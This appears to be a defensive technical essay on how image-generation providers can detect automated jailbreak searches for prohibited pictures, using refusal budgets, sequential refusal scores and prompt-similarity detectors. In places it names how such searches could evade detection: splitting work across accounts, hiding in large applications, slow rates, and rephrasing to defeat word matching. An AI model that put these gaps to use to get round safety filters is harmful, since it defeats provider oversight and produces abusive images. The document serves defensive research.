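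Customers reach higher tiers mainly by spending money. *OpenAI API rate limits*, a guide by the software vendor Respan, puts the thresholds at $5 for Build, $100 for Launch and $500 for Grow. OpenAI's own guide omits these figures. The payments buy credit that an attacker can spend on the search. Google also requires a wait. Its second tier requires $100 in spending and three days since the first payment, and its third requires $1,000 and 30 days. The wait is probably more useful for detection than the spending requirement, because the provider collects a month of records before the account gets its fastest access.

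### The bill

A 1024 × 1024 picture from GPT Image 2.5 costs about $0.013 at medium quality and $0.053 at high quality, according to Grida's *GPT Image 2.5*, citing OpenAI's price calculator. At these prices, 4,000 pictures cost $53 at medium quality or $211 at high quality. The prompts would add about $2 if each were 100 tokens long. OpenAI charges the same price per token for the newer 2.6 models, so the bill should be similar if they use about as many tokens per picture.

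xAI's *Pricing* lists $0.02 per picture for its older image model, which makes $80, and $0.04 to $0.08 for the newer one, or $160 to $320. These sums are for the pictures only and leave out the searcher's own costs for writing prompts and judging results.

A bill of this size might deter a teenager, but it would deter few people with a serious purpose. Someone who already has good strategies would pay even less. RISE's finished strategies had a 3.3% success rate on GPT-Image-2. At that rate, a success takes about 90 calls, which would cost between $1.20 and $4.75 at GPT Image 2.5 prices.

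### A studio with the same number of pictures

A design studio that needs four views of each of a thousand products for a catalogue also generates 4,000 images, so a limit on volume restricts it exactly as much as the search. The job takes an afternoon on OpenAI's Build tier. On Google's lowest paid tier it uses four daily quotas, which is too slow if the catalogue goes to print the next day. At 100 images a day it would take 40 days, and the studio would presumably switch to a competitor.

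Customers already complain about much looser limits. In *Introducing gpt-image-2*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asks for more than 250 images a minute and reports having 5,000 requests a minute on Nano Banana 2. In *Can someone clarify the rate limits for the Gemini 2.5 Flash Image*, a paying customer reports a 15-minute block after about 200 requests, sent at roughly one a second. (The error message mentions the customer's internet address, and the customer was building an app at the time, so the block may have come from some other part of the app and not from Google's image service.)

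Batch processing lets a provider limit searches more strictly than studios. Customers submit a large set of requests and collect the results later. Google sets separate limits for batches, and xAI doesn't count them towards its rate limits, although it charges the normal price for images. OpenAI's Flare 2.5 model doesn't support batches. A studio knows all its prompts in advance and can wait overnight, but a searcher needs the scores from one generation of prompts before writing the next. xAI says that most batches finish within 24 hours, so a search of thirty generations could take up to a month. A provider could therefore keep its live limits fairly low and its batch limits generous. It would still have to monitor batches, because a searcher who already has finished strategies needs much less feedback.

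### A budget for refused requests

A provider can also limit refusals separately from total request volume. Each refusal takes a token from a second bucket, which successful requests don't use. When that bucket is empty, the account has to wait, even if it has plenty of ordinary requests left.

If a share r of an account's calls ends in a refusal, a budget of B refusals a day allows B/r calls a day. The following figures assume a budget of 100 and a studio that has 1% of its requests refused, and they take the other shares from OpenAI's test of hostile prompts on Images 2.5:

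| Traffic | Share refused | Calls allowed per day | Time for 4,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studio | 1% (assumed) | 10,000 | No delay |
| Political images | 9.2% | 1,087 | 3.7 days |
| Violence and gore | 16.3% | 613 | 6.5 days |
| Sexual images | 89.1% | 112 | 36 days |

This budget limits a search for sexual images nearly as severely as a cap of 100 images a day, without affecting the studio. It is much weaker against searches for political images, and it should weaken further against any search that learns to avoid refusals. No public study appears to have tested such a budget on image prompts, and the rate-limit guides of OpenAI, Google and xAI don't list one.

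Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr make the underlying argument in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023). Research on attacks against classifiers had usually measured the cost of an attack by its total number of queries. They argue that queries which the system flags as bad should count for more, because they can lead to throttling or the loss of the account. In its simplest form, the cost is then

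cost = a × (unflagged queries) + b × (flagged queries), with b larger than a.

The refusal budget sets how much time an ordinary call (a) and a refused call (b) each take from the account's allowance. At a limit of 20 images a minute, an ordinary call uses 3 seconds. At a limit of 100 refusals a day, a refused call uses 14.4 minutes, or 288 times as much. The argument applies only partly to image generators, because a search there can also learn from harmless pictures, which nobody flags.

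Providers also set a and b through their pricing, perhaps unintentionally. xAI charges for generated pictures that turn out to break its rules, and in one of its two image APIs it adds a $0.05 fee for each request it catches before generation, which is two and a half times the price of a picture from its older model. If xAI caught 89% of a 4,000-call search this way, the fees would total $178, compared with $2 for a studio with 40 refusals. Black Forest Labs doesn't charge for moderated requests, so a refused call there costs less than a successful one.

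A fixed refusal budget doesn't scale with an account's traffic. An application that makes 100,000 images a day and has 1% of them refused would use up a budget of 100 refusals within a few hours. The provider could instead let each delivered picture add a twentieth of a token to the refusal bucket, so that an account runs out only if more than about 4.8% of its requests are refused. But then someone could run an entire search for sexual images through that application in one day without emptying the bucket. The search would add some 3,560 refusals to the usual 1,000, while the delivered pictures would add nearly 5,000 tokens. For large customers, a refusal budget probably has to apply to each end user.

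The budget also has to allow for legitimate users who get many refusals by bad luck. The developer with the goth aerobics show lost six pictures in one request, and a few rewordings of it could bring twenty refusals in minutes. That would exceed a budget of 10 but not one of 100. The penalty is only a delay, so the provider doesn't have to accuse anyone.

### How limits help a detector

Hitting a rate limit is poor evidence of an automated search. Busy programs do it routinely, and OpenAI's official client libraries automatically resend requests that the limit has rejected. These retries also put exact repeats in the log, so a detector that measures repetition should first remove every request that got a 429 error.

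Limits help mainly by giving the detector time to flag a search before it finishes. If a provider reviews its accounts once an hour, a search at 20 images a minute makes up to 1,200 calls between reviews, less than a third of a RISE run. At 150 a minute, the whole run can fit between two reviews. A provider that has commercial reasons not to lower its limits can get the same effect by reviewing accounts more often. Dividing a search among several accounts weakens both measures.

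Very large searches are the easiest to slow down. The attack that the UK's AI Security Institute ran on text classifiers needed about 660,000 queries, which would take almost two years at 1,000 a day but only 44 hours at 250 a minute. Rate limits barely affect small searches. MACPrompt's 30 or so calls per starting prompt take six minutes at 5 images a minute. A cap of 100 images a day would make the studio wait 40 days, but someone who has finished strategies and succeeds once every 90 calls would still get about one success a day.

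## Scoring each account by its refusals

A refusal budget slows down any account that exhausts it, but it doesn't show whether the account is running a search. A provider that wants to review or close accounts therefore also needs a detector. The simplest one flags any account that gets too many refusals in a fixed period, say 20 in an hour.

### Counting refusals in an hour

A count of refusals ignores the requests that succeed. An application that sends 10,000 requests an hour and has 2% of them refused gets 200 refusals, ten times the limit. An attacker who makes 15 calls an hour never reaches the limit, even if every call fails, and could still finish a full RISE run in 11 days.

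Network security had the same problem with port scans, in which an outsider probes many addresses on a network to find vulnerable computers. Early detectors counted how many addresses one visitor contacted in a set time. Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, point out that slow scanners evade these detectors, while harmless web crawlers trigger them. In logs from two research laboratories, they found that the share of a visitor's connections that failed separated scanners from other visitors, but the number of failures didn't. Apart from the known attackers, nearly all visitors had either all of their connections fail or none.

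An image provider is unlikely to see such a clean split, because OpenAI's hostile test prompts for Images 2.5 were blocked between 9% and 89% of the time, depending on the subject.

### Adding up the evidence

Jung and colleagues replaced the count with the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It compares two hypotheses, here that an account belongs to an ordinary customer and that it is running a search. The provider first chooses four numbers: the refusal rate of ordinary accounts (p₀), the refusal rate of searches (p₁), the false-positive rate it will tolerate (α) and the share of searches it is willing to miss (m). The test then works as follows:

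1. The account's score starts at 0.
2. Each refusal adds ln(p₁/p₀), a positive number.
3. Each pass, meaning a request that returns a picture, adds ln((1−p₁)/(1−p₀)), a negative number.
4. If the score reaches ln((1−m)/α), the test raises an alarm.
5. If the score falls to ln(m/(1−α)), the test clears the account.
6. Between these two thresholds, the test waits for the next request.

The score is the logarithm of a ratio, which is how many times more probable the account's history would be for a search than for an ordinary customer. The upper threshold therefore limits false positives. Suppose the alarm sounds at a ratio of 99,000. Every history that ends in an alarm is then at least 99,000 times less probable for an ordinary customer than for a search. For a search, the probabilities of all those histories add up to at most 1, so an ordinary customer's chance of setting off the alarm is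 at most 1 in 99,000.

The thresholds depend only on the error rates that the provider accepts. The two refusal rates determine how quickly the score moves.

### A worked example

The rates in this example are illustrative, since no provider seems to have published real ones. Suppose the filters refuse 2% of requests from ordinary accounts and 40% of those from searches, and the provider accepts a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 and a miss rate of 1%. A refusal then adds ln(0.40/0.02) = 3.00 to the score, and a pass subtracts 0.49. The test raises an alarm if the score reaches ln(0.99/0.00001) = 11.5 and clears the account if it falls to −4.6.

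An account with five refusals in its first ten requests might produce these scores:

| Request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | refusal | pass | pass | refusal | pass | refusal | pass | pass | refusal | refusal |
| Score | 3.00 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 5.01 | 4.52 | 7.52 | 7.02 | 6.53 | 9.53 | 12.53 |

The tenth request raises the alarm. Four refusals in a row would have done so after the fourth.

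A search's score rises by 0.4 × 3.00 − 0.6 × 0.49 = 0.90 per request on average, so the test flags it after about 13 requests. The true average is about one request higher, because the last refusal usually carries the score past the threshold. An ordinary account's score falls by 0.42 per request on average, and the test clears it after about 11 requests.

Thirteen requests is very few, given that RISE makes 9 to 15 calls on the first trial of a single strategy. Even MACPrompt, which makes so few calls per starting prompt (about 30) that a rate limit would hardly affect it, would often run long enough to flag. The score ignores time, so a search at 15 calls an hour triggers the alarm after as many requests as one at 15 a minute. Speed matters only because a faster search can send more requests before the provider reacts. A program running fifteen requests in parallel may have sent another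 batch by then. *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Schechter, Jung and Berger, 2004) combined a sequential test with a limit on connection rates, and an image provider could pair the two for the same reason.

Jung and colleagues' program stops monitoring a visitor once it reaches a decision. That was reasonable for logs covering one day, but an image account may last for years, and its user may start searching at any time. The provider therefore has to restart the test whenever it clears an account. The false-positive rate then applies to each test, so an innocent user who makes enough requests will eventually trigger an alarm by chance.

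With restarts, the average number of requests before an alarm depends on the account's real refusal rate roughly as follows. The rates for hostile prompts come from OpenAI's test of the larger Images 2.5 model:

| Traffic | Share refused | Requests before an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images | 89.1% | About 5 |
| Illustrative search | 40% | About 13 |
| Horror film studio (assumed) | 20% | About 50 |
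| Violence and gore | 16.3% | About 90 |
| Hate | 11.9% | About 300 |
| Political images | 9.2% | About 1,000 |
| Ordinary account | 2% | Over a million |

The score tends to rise for any account with more than 14% of its requests refused. A search for political images would usually pass several dozen tests before one flagged it by chance, and by then it could have finished a quarter of a RISE run. The test would flag the horror studio within days, although the studio has done nothing wrong. The test compares only two hypotheses, and a harmless customer with a 20% refusal rate looks much more like the search than like the ordinary account. The provider could raise p₀ to 10% to protect such customers, but the test would then need about 36 requests to flag the search. To avoid flagging crawlers, Jung and colleagues made the same kind of trade by assuming that ordinary visitors fail 20% of the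 time, although almost none did.

Changes to the filter also make the score less reliable. Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011), in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, reexamined the method for networks where computers and services come and go, which can make harmless connections fail. Similarly, a stricter filter on an image service can refuse more ordinary requests. If an update raised an ordinary account's refusal rate from 2% to 5% and the provider left the test unchanged, the account would trigger a false alarm about once in 25,000 requests instead of less than once in a million.

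A model that turns hostile requests into harmless pictures also weakens the score. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 compares its normal mode with a "thinking" mode that OpenAI trained to do this. Before any blocking, violations made up 22.0% of the pictures in normal mode and 6.7% in thinking mode. Thinking mode is safer, but it gives the image filter fewer pictures to refuse, so the detector has fewer refusals to count. The provider could recover some of the evidence by including the prompt filter's measurements in the score even when the customer received a picture. A request that nearly failed the filter would then raise the score.

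### How the test did on network scans

Jung and colleagues tried their sequential test on a day of traffic at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. It caught all 121 scanners that the site's own detector had flagged, after they had contacted an average of four addresses. The site's detector had a threshold of 20 addresses and needed 21.4 on average. Snort, another detection program, flagged visitors that contacted five addresses within a minute. It caught 63 of the 121 scanners and wrongly flagged 57 of 2,811 benign visitors, compared with 30 for the sequential test.

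The sequential test also flagged 659 of 692 suspected scanners, none of which the site's detector had caught. This result deserves less weight because Jung and colleagues had identified the suspects by their share of failed connections, which is the property the test measures. They call their own argument "nearly circular".

These results come from network connections, with assumed failure rates of 20% for ordinary visitors and 80% for scanners. The test takes longer when the two rates are closer together. If the failure rate for scanners is 60%, the expected number of addresses rises from 5.4 to 11.8.

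### Refusals that come in runs

The calculation above assumes that each request has the same chance of refusal, regardless of whether the previous one was refused. Customers violate this assumption when they reword a harmless prompt after a refusal, because the new version may well fail for the same reason. The sample code in OpenAI's image guide has applications tell blocked users to revise the prompt and try again. In *API Issue*, the developer with the goth aerobics show had an AI reword the idea and got another refusal.

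Clustered refusals greatly increase false positives. Suppose ordinary accounts still have a 2% refusal rate overall, but after one refusal the next request is refused half the time. The chance that an account's first four requests are all refused is then 0.02 × 0.5³, or 1 in 400, so one new customer in 400 would trigger the alarm almost at once. If refusals were independent, the chance would be 0.02⁴, or about 1 in 6 million.

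Scoring each picture separately can make this worse. The detector would add 18 points for the developer's six refused pictures and raise the alarm on a single request.

Jung and colleagues avoided a similar problem by counting only a visitor's first attempt to reach each address. A provider could count only the first call for each prompt, ignoring repeats in the same request or later. RISE makes three calls per prompt, so the test would need about 39 calls to cover 13 different prompts, still only 1% of a full run. The provider could also count all reworded versions of a prompt as one. That would protect the developer, but RISE's evolution phase would then count as only the three to five scenes it works with, too few for the test to flag reliably.

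A better remedy is to use separate refusal rates for requests that follow a refusal. Suppose the next request after a refusal is also refused 60% of the time in searches and 50% of the time in ordinary accounts. A second refusal in a row then adds only ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 to the score. A refusal after a pass adds about 3.3, because ordinary accounts rarely start a new run of refusals. With overall refusal rates still at 2% for ordinary accounts and 40% for searches, the test would need nearly 30 requests to flag a search, about twice as many as before.

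Jung and colleagues considered the opposite approach for port scans, treating two consecutive failures as more suspicious than two separated by a success. An image customer has an innocent reason for consecutive failures, and a detector would have to allow for it.

### Searches and people who ask outright

Someone who keeps asking for nude pictures in plain words would trigger the alarm faster than most automated searches. If the filters refuse 80% of that person's requests, the score rises by an average of 2.3 per request and reaches the threshold in about five. The alarm therefore doesn't show that a program is choosing the prompts.

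More refusals wouldn't necessarily indicate an automated search rather than direct requests. If searches are refused 40% of the time and direct requests 80%, each refusal halves the odds that an account is running a search, and each pass triples them. For sexual images, both may be refused nearly every time, so the outcomes would barely help to distinguish them.

The provider could run a second test on accounts that trigger the first, with other features of the requests:

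- **Variety of wording.** A direct request tends to stay plain, while RISE keeps finding new ways to describe the same few scenes. Jung, Milito and Paxson (2008), in *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms*, built a sequential test on how fast a computer contacts new destinations. A provider could similarly score how fast an account produces new wordings for the same subject. Variety on its own proves little, since a busy studio also sends many different prompts.
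- **Exact repeats.** If direct requesters repeated an earlier prompt in a fifth of their calls, against two thirds for RISE, each repeat would add ln(0.67/0.2), or about 1.2. That figure for direct requesters is a guess.
- **Persistence after refusal.** Suppose a person has a 70% chance of continuing after each refusal, while a program always continues until it has used up its budget. Each further attempt then adds ln(1/0.7) = 0.36, and thirteen of them make a search about 100 times more likely relative to a person.

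Persistence is probably the most useful of these because it works even when every request fails. But how much it should count depends on how long real people keep trying, which nobody seems to have measured on an image service. A constant 70% would also understate how long the most stubborn people keep trying. If one person in fifty never gives up, thirteen further attempts, or any larger number, can make a search at most 50 times more likely.

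The provider also can't add these scores together as if they were independent. An account that sends one blocked prompt three times produces three refusals, two repeats and two signs of persistence, all from the same decision, so the total would count that decision several times. A combined model would have to learn how the features occur together from examples of both real searches and real customers.

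### What providers say they do

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, says its abuse monitoring considers how often a customer's prompts and outputs contain harmful content and how severe that content is. The company analyses both text and images for patterns that suggest a breach of its terms. Authorised employees may then review the flagged material and correct the software's judgment. Microsoft notifies the customer or takes action once the abuse passes a threshold.

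This is close to a refusal score that also accounts for severity. It would probably catch someone who repeatedly asks for prohibited images in plain words. It might also catch many automated searches, but a search that gets mostly harmless pictures would add little to the score.

OpenAI describes a more explicit sequence for text requests to GPT-5. It sorts requests by risk, and an organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk levels gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a time limit, usually seven days, the organisation loses access. A seven-day limit would be far too long to stop a prompt search. At 20 images a minute, the limit on OpenAI's lowest paid tier for GPT-Image-2, an account could make about 200,000 images in that time, enough for 50 full runs of RISE.

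OpenAI's image documents give less detail. Its review for biological risks, which can end in a suspension, also uses the verdicts of its image safety model as signs of repeated misuse. The system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 mention broader "offline and online monitoring" for images but don't explain how it works. Neither company appears to publish its thresholds, so an outsider can't calculate how many requests a search could make before either system reacted.

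### Many users behind one key

If the provider keeps one score for an application with thousands of users, a search can go undetected among the other users' requests. With the rates from the worked example, a search would have to make up about 32% of the application's requests before the score tended to rise. A search that adds 4,000 calls in one day to an application that makes 100,000 images a day accounts for only about 4% of requests.

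Large applications also trigger false alarms because the test runs so often on their requests. At 100,000 requests a day, a test that averages a few million requests between false alarms would still raise one every month or so, and runs of ordinary refusals would make them far more frequent. The network test had the same weakness. Before some corrections, 29 of its 33 false positives at the Berkeley laboratory were crawlers and proxies (computers that forward traffic for many people). Jung and colleagues suggest stricter thresholds for these sources, or blocks that expire automatically.

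A more direct solution for image services is to use the stable identifier that OpenAI asks developers to send for each end user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends hashing the username or email address, which scrambles it so that the original isn't revealed. The provider can then score each user separately and apply the test as it would to an individual account.

Identifiers also let a provider suspend one user without suspending everyone else. In its rules on cybersecurity misuse, OpenAI says it may suspend only the affected user if an organisation sends identifiers, and the whole organisation if it doesn't. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* gives the same reason for passing identifiers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Vercel's gateway forwards developers' requests to several model providers, which puts another company between those providers and the developers' users. On Azure,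 a report for developers lists potentially abusive users if the application sends user information with its calls.

All these systems rely on the developer to supply the identifier, which is a weakness. OpenAI recommends identifiers but doesn't require them. Applications that let people in without an account can send a session identifier instead, which may give someone a fresh score on each visit. Identifiers also don't carry over between OpenAI's APIs unless the developer sends the same value to each, so a careless developer can split one person's history. A dishonest developer could invent as many users as needed. The provider should therefore keep a score for the organisation as well as for each identifier, with a rate p₀ fitted to that organisation's normal traffic.

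OpenAI's documentation describes restrictions on individual users for suspicious biological, chemical and cybersecurity activity. Its Images API accepts identifiers for individual users, but it is unclear whether the company uses them to block people who search for prohibited images.

### Customers whose prompts the provider doesn't keep

Some business customers have agreements under which the provider doesn't store their prompts or doesn't let its staff read them. Microsoft, for example, offers modified abuse monitoring, in which its employees don't carry out human review. It is available to customers with their own Microsoft account team and to members of certain programmes, with stricter conditions for some advanced models.

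The basic refusal test can still work for these customers. It needs only the current score and the outcome of the next request, so the provider can discard the prompt as soon as the filters have checked it. To count exact repeats, the provider could also store a hash of each prompt. An identical prompt would produce the same hash, but changing one letter would usually produce a completely different one. Measuring the variety of wording requires the text or a detailed numerical description of it, which may reveal more than the contract allows. The contract presumably also determines whether the provider can keep even a running score.

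Reviewing an alarm is harder than raising one. In OpenAI's alerts about potentially harmful actions by AI agents, the field that explains the reason is empty for customers with zero data retention. Similarly, someone reviewing an alarm from a refusal score might see in the log that the filters refused five of the account's last ten requests, but couldn't check whether the customer wanted a nude picture of a classmate or a picture of an aerobics show.

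## Finding related prompts across the request history

A refusal score works badly against a search that produces mostly harmless pictures, such as a search for political images. The prompts may reveal the search sooner, because they repeat the same few subjects whether or not the filters refuse them.

Researchers have built several detectors that look for related requests, but nearly all of them protect image classifiers, which are programs that name the object in a picture. No one has tested how well these designs would work on prompts for image generators.

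### The parts of a similarity detector

Someone who wants to fool an image classifier usually alters a photograph slightly, sends it to the classifier and uses the result to choose the next alteration. The goal is an adversarial example, a picture that looks almost the same as the original to a person but gets the wrong label. This often takes thousands of queries, most of them tiny variations on one picture. Li, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *Blacklight*, ran eight such attacks and found that consecutive queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than two random ordinary pictures.

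The detectors that exploit this closeness share a common design, which Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, set out. For prompts, it would work like this:

1. A feature extractor turns each new prompt into something that software can compare, such as a list of numbers or a set of hashes.
2. A store holds the features of earlier requests for a limited time.
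3. A distance measure gives the gap between the new prompt and the stored ones.
4. If the gap is smaller than a threshold, the detector flags the request.
5. The provider acts on the flag, for example by rejecting the request or reviewing the account.

An adversarial example has to stay close to the original picture, or a person would notice the change, so the attacker's queries are similar to one another whatever method the attacker uses. A prompt search has to produce pictures with the same prohibited content, but its wording can vary widely because thousands of different sentences can describe one picture. A detector for prompts therefore has to compare meaning, and similarity in meaning is harder to measure than a difference in pixels.

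### Searching one account's history

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, keep a separate request history for each account. A small neural network, called an encoder, turns each picture into 256 numbers. Chen and colleagues trained the encoder to give similar numbers to a picture and an altered copy, such as a rotated or brightened one, and different numbers to unrelated pictures.

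For each new query, the detector finds the 50 nearest queries in the account's history and averages their distances:

score = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₅₀) / 50

The detector flags a query if its score is below the threshold. The score is an average over 50 neighbours, so one accidental near-duplicate can't trigger a flag. Using more neighbours would allow a slightly higher threshold at the same false-positive rate, but the detector would have to wait for more queries before it could flag anything. The benefit levelled off at around 50 neighbours.

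Chen and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes. They chose the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training pictures if somebody sent them in random order. Then they ran two attacks, letting each continue after every detection until it succeeded:

| Attack | Average queries to succeed | Average detections |
|---|---|---|
| NES, which estimates the most useful direction of change | 325,200 | 6,377 |
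| Boundary Attack, which follows the border between two labels | 14,720 | 288 |

Both work out at one detection for every 51 queries. That is about as fast as the design allows, since it needs 50 earlier queries and can clear the history after each detection. (Each detection would cost the attacker an account.)

A provider could replace the picture encoder with a text encoder, a network that turns a prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. It could train the encoder in a similar way, so that two descriptions of the same scene get close embeddings and descriptions of different scenes get distant ones. This training wouldn't require adversarial prompts, because ordinary examples, such as two descriptions of a blue apple, would be enough.

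Fifty neighbours may also be a reasonable number for prompts. Ordinary sessions in DiffusionDB averaged about 14 prompts, while a scene in RISE's evolution phase gets 170 to 280. If the detector counts identical prompts once and the search rotates among three to five scenes, one scene reaches its fifty-first prompt after roughly 460 to 770 calls, or 11% to 19% of a full run. At GPT-Image-2's average success rate for that phase, two to four prompts would have succeeded by then. MACPrompt makes only about 30 calls per starting prompt, so it would finish before the detector could flag anything.

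The 0.1% false-positive rate is much less likely to carry over to a real service. Chen and colleagues measured it on unrelated pictures in random order, but customers of an image service spend much of their time revising one idea. Chen and colleagues say that a real service may need a lower rate. If every image came from its own request, a rate of 0.1% would produce 4 million false positives a week at OpenAI's volume.

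### One store for all accounts

Blacklight compares each query with those from every account, so changing accounts doesn't give the attacker a fresh history. This requires a much faster comparison. Blacklight makes a compact fingerprint of each picture in four steps:

1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that very small changes mostly disappear.
2. It slides a short window along the row of rounded values and hashes the contents at each position. A CIFAR-10 picture gives 3,053 hashes.
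3. It sorts the hashes by number and keeps the top 50 as the fingerprint.
4. It looks up these hashes in the store and flags the picture if any earlier fingerprint shares more than 25 of them.

The lookup takes about the same time regardless of how many fingerprints are stored. With a million earlier queries, Blacklight took 4 to 8 milliseconds to check a CIFAR-10 image. The 2019 detector took 12 seconds when Li, Shan and colleagues put all the queries into one history.

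The Blacklight paper tested the system against eight attacks on four classifiers, one for handwritten digits, one for traffic signs and two for ordinary photographs. Blacklight detected every attack. It needed an average of 2 to 8 queries to detect each one, except for the Boundary Attack, which took 18 to 42. When the system rejected every flagged query, none of the attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries.

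The false positives are more informative for an image generator, because Li, Shan and colleagues also tested pictures that resemble one another for innocent reasons:

| Ordinary pictures | Share wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Flickr photographs found with the same keyword | 0.37% on average, from 0.03% to 1.01% depending on the keyword |
| Frames from videos of celebrities | 1.74% |

The picture hash dhash, which tolerates larger changes, wrongly flagged over 10% of the Flickr pictures and 67% of the video frames. Blacklight does well partly because it matches only nearly identical pictures, but such narrow matching would miss much of a modern prompt search.

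Both tests left out exact duplicates, about 1,000 for each set of 80,000 Flickr pictures. Ordinary customers of an image generator send exact repeats all the time, so its detector would have to treat them separately.

In a store shared by all accounts, prompts from unrelated users can also look related. After a popular film comes out, thousands of people may ask for the same character in the same pose. Many applications put the customer's few words into a long fixed instruction, which makes all their prompts look nearly identical. The provider could remove text that recurs in most of an application's requests before comparing them, and give less weight to matches on a subject that many unrelated accounts are requesting that day.

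Li, Shan and colleagues also tested Blacklight on text, using film reviews and three attacks on programs that classify them. Blacklight detected all three attacks, typically by the second query, and wrongly flagged 0.49% of ordinary reviews. This is encouraging, but those attacks change a review as little as possible, so they are more like SneakyPrompt, which changes a few word fragments at a time, than like a search that rewrites the whole prompt.

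### Comparing prompts

The closest equivalent of Blacklight's fingerprint for prompts is a set of hashed word sequences. The detector breaks each prompt into overlapping runs of two or more words, hashes each run and counts the hashes that two prompts share. An embedding instead represents roughly what a prompt means, so two prompts can have similar embeddings without sharing any words.

The following example compares four prompts with "a blue apple on a wooden table". The overlap is the number of distinct words (or word pairs) that appear in both prompts, divided by the number that appear in either. The embedding similarities are invented for illustration, since real values depend on the encoder.

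| Prompt | Word overlap | Word-pair overlap | Embedding similarity (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a blue apple on a white table" | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| "a green apple on a wooden table" | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| "orchard fruit the colour of a clear sky, resting on oak boards" | 0.13 | 0 | 0.62 |
| "a red car on a wooden bridge" | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The prompt about orchard fruit describes the blue apple again, but it shares no word pairs with the original. The red car prompt is a closer match by word overlap. Matching hashed word sequences would therefore find a search that edits one prompt but miss one that rephrases it. With these embedding values, a threshold of 0.6 would catch the rephrased prompt, but it would also match the green apple prompt, which may have come from a greengrocer.

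Hashed sequences are still worth keeping for exact repeats and small edits, because they need little compute and a match is easy to explain to a reviewer. Comparing embeddings takes more compute, which matters a great deal in a store that gains hundreds of millions of prompts a day. It hardly matters within one account, since the average DiffusionDB user had only 180 interactions, and comparing a new prompt with 180 others is almost instant.

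The usual solution is an approximate nearest-neighbour index, which groups the stored embeddings into neighbourhoods in advance and compares a new prompt only with embeddings in the closest neighbourhoods. It sometimes misses a close match, but if an automated search has already sent 200 prompts about one scene, the index only has to find some of them.

Random errors in an index are less worrying than errors an attacker can cause on purpose. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, point out that fast comparisons only approximate the similarity the defender cares about, so the detector can treat two similar queries as distant. They recommend adding randomness to the comparison and keeping it secret. For prompts, the provider could also run an exact comparison between the store and a small random sample of each day's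 requests, to estimate how many matches the index misses.

### Families of prompts and their refusals

One close match is weak evidence of an attack, since the customer may simply have changed a colour. A large group of related prompts is better evidence. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector, QPA, that looks for such groups. QPA adds each new query to a graph and links it to the most similar earlier queries. Ordinary pictures mostly stay scattered in the graph, but an attack's queries form a tree as the attacker tries many small variations, moves to a better starting point and tries variations on that.

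QPA checks the graph in two stages. A quick calculation adds up the similarities and rules out most ordinary queries, then a graph neural network examines the structure of what remains. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested QPA with six attacks on four image datasets and report a false-positive rate of 0.04% when the traffic contained many unrelated queries. QPA also keeps suspicious graphs in memory and periodically clears the rest, whereas Blacklight's designers expect a provider to empty the whole store every day or two. A search limited to 100 images a day takes 40 days, so a detector whose store is cleared every night would never hold more than a few percent of the search.

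A person revising a prompt probably leaves a chain, each version derived from the one before. An evolutionary search branches more. In the blue apple example, the program keeps five prompts and derives the next twenty from them, so each parent has four children on average. A detector could measure this branching, but it links each prompt to the most similar one, which in RISE may not be its parent, because RISE evolves strategies and writes new prompts from them. Some customers also produce families with many branches. A studio that requests images of a thousand products against the same white background would have one of the largest families on the service.

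Chains of links can also join unrelated prompts. The blue apple is close to the green apple, the green apple is close to a green pear, and a few steps later the family contains a green car. In a shared store, this could eventually put prompts from half the customers into one family. One remedy is to use the rule from Chen and colleagues, which admits a prompt only if it is close to many existing members on average.

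The refusals in a family help distinguish the studio from the search. Suppose a family has 200 different prompts and the provider counts only the first call for each. If the filters refuse 2% of ordinary requests and 9.2% of those in a search for political images, an ordinary family would have about 4 refusals and the search about 18. The 14 additional refusals are easy to see within the family, but they would be hard to notice among the usual 2,000 in an application that makes 100,000 images a day.

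The provider could run the sequential test from the previous section on each family instead of on each account. The test was slow to flag political searches because it was set up for searches that have 40% of their requests refused. If the provider set that rate to 9.2%, the test would need about 160 requests, which is fewer than the 170 or more prompts in a single RISE scene. A test this sensitive would be unusable if run on every account, because the score would tend to rise for anyone with more than about 5% of their requests refused. It makes more sense to run it only on the few families that are already unusually large.

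A high refusal rate may also mean that the filter wrongly blocks a harmless subject. Two hundred versions of the goth aerobics show could then look more suspicious than a political search. The provider can check this by comparing the family's refusal rate with the rate for similar requests from other customers. If dozens of unrelated accounts ask for aerobics shows and are all refused, the filter is the more likely cause.

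Grouping prompts into families by subject would split the prompts from RISE's exploitation phase across families, because their scenes keep changing. The provider could train a second encoder to recognise writing style regardless of subject, as author-identification software tries to do. It is unclear how well this would work on prompts of one or two sentences.

### Changes over time

A detector can also examine how each query differs from the previous one. Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap: Detecting Black-box Adversarial Attacks in the Making*, represent every query x as a list of numbers and calculate the change between consecutive queries, δᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁. They then take the cosine of the angle between one change and the next:

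delta similarity = cos(δᵢ₋₁, δᵢ)

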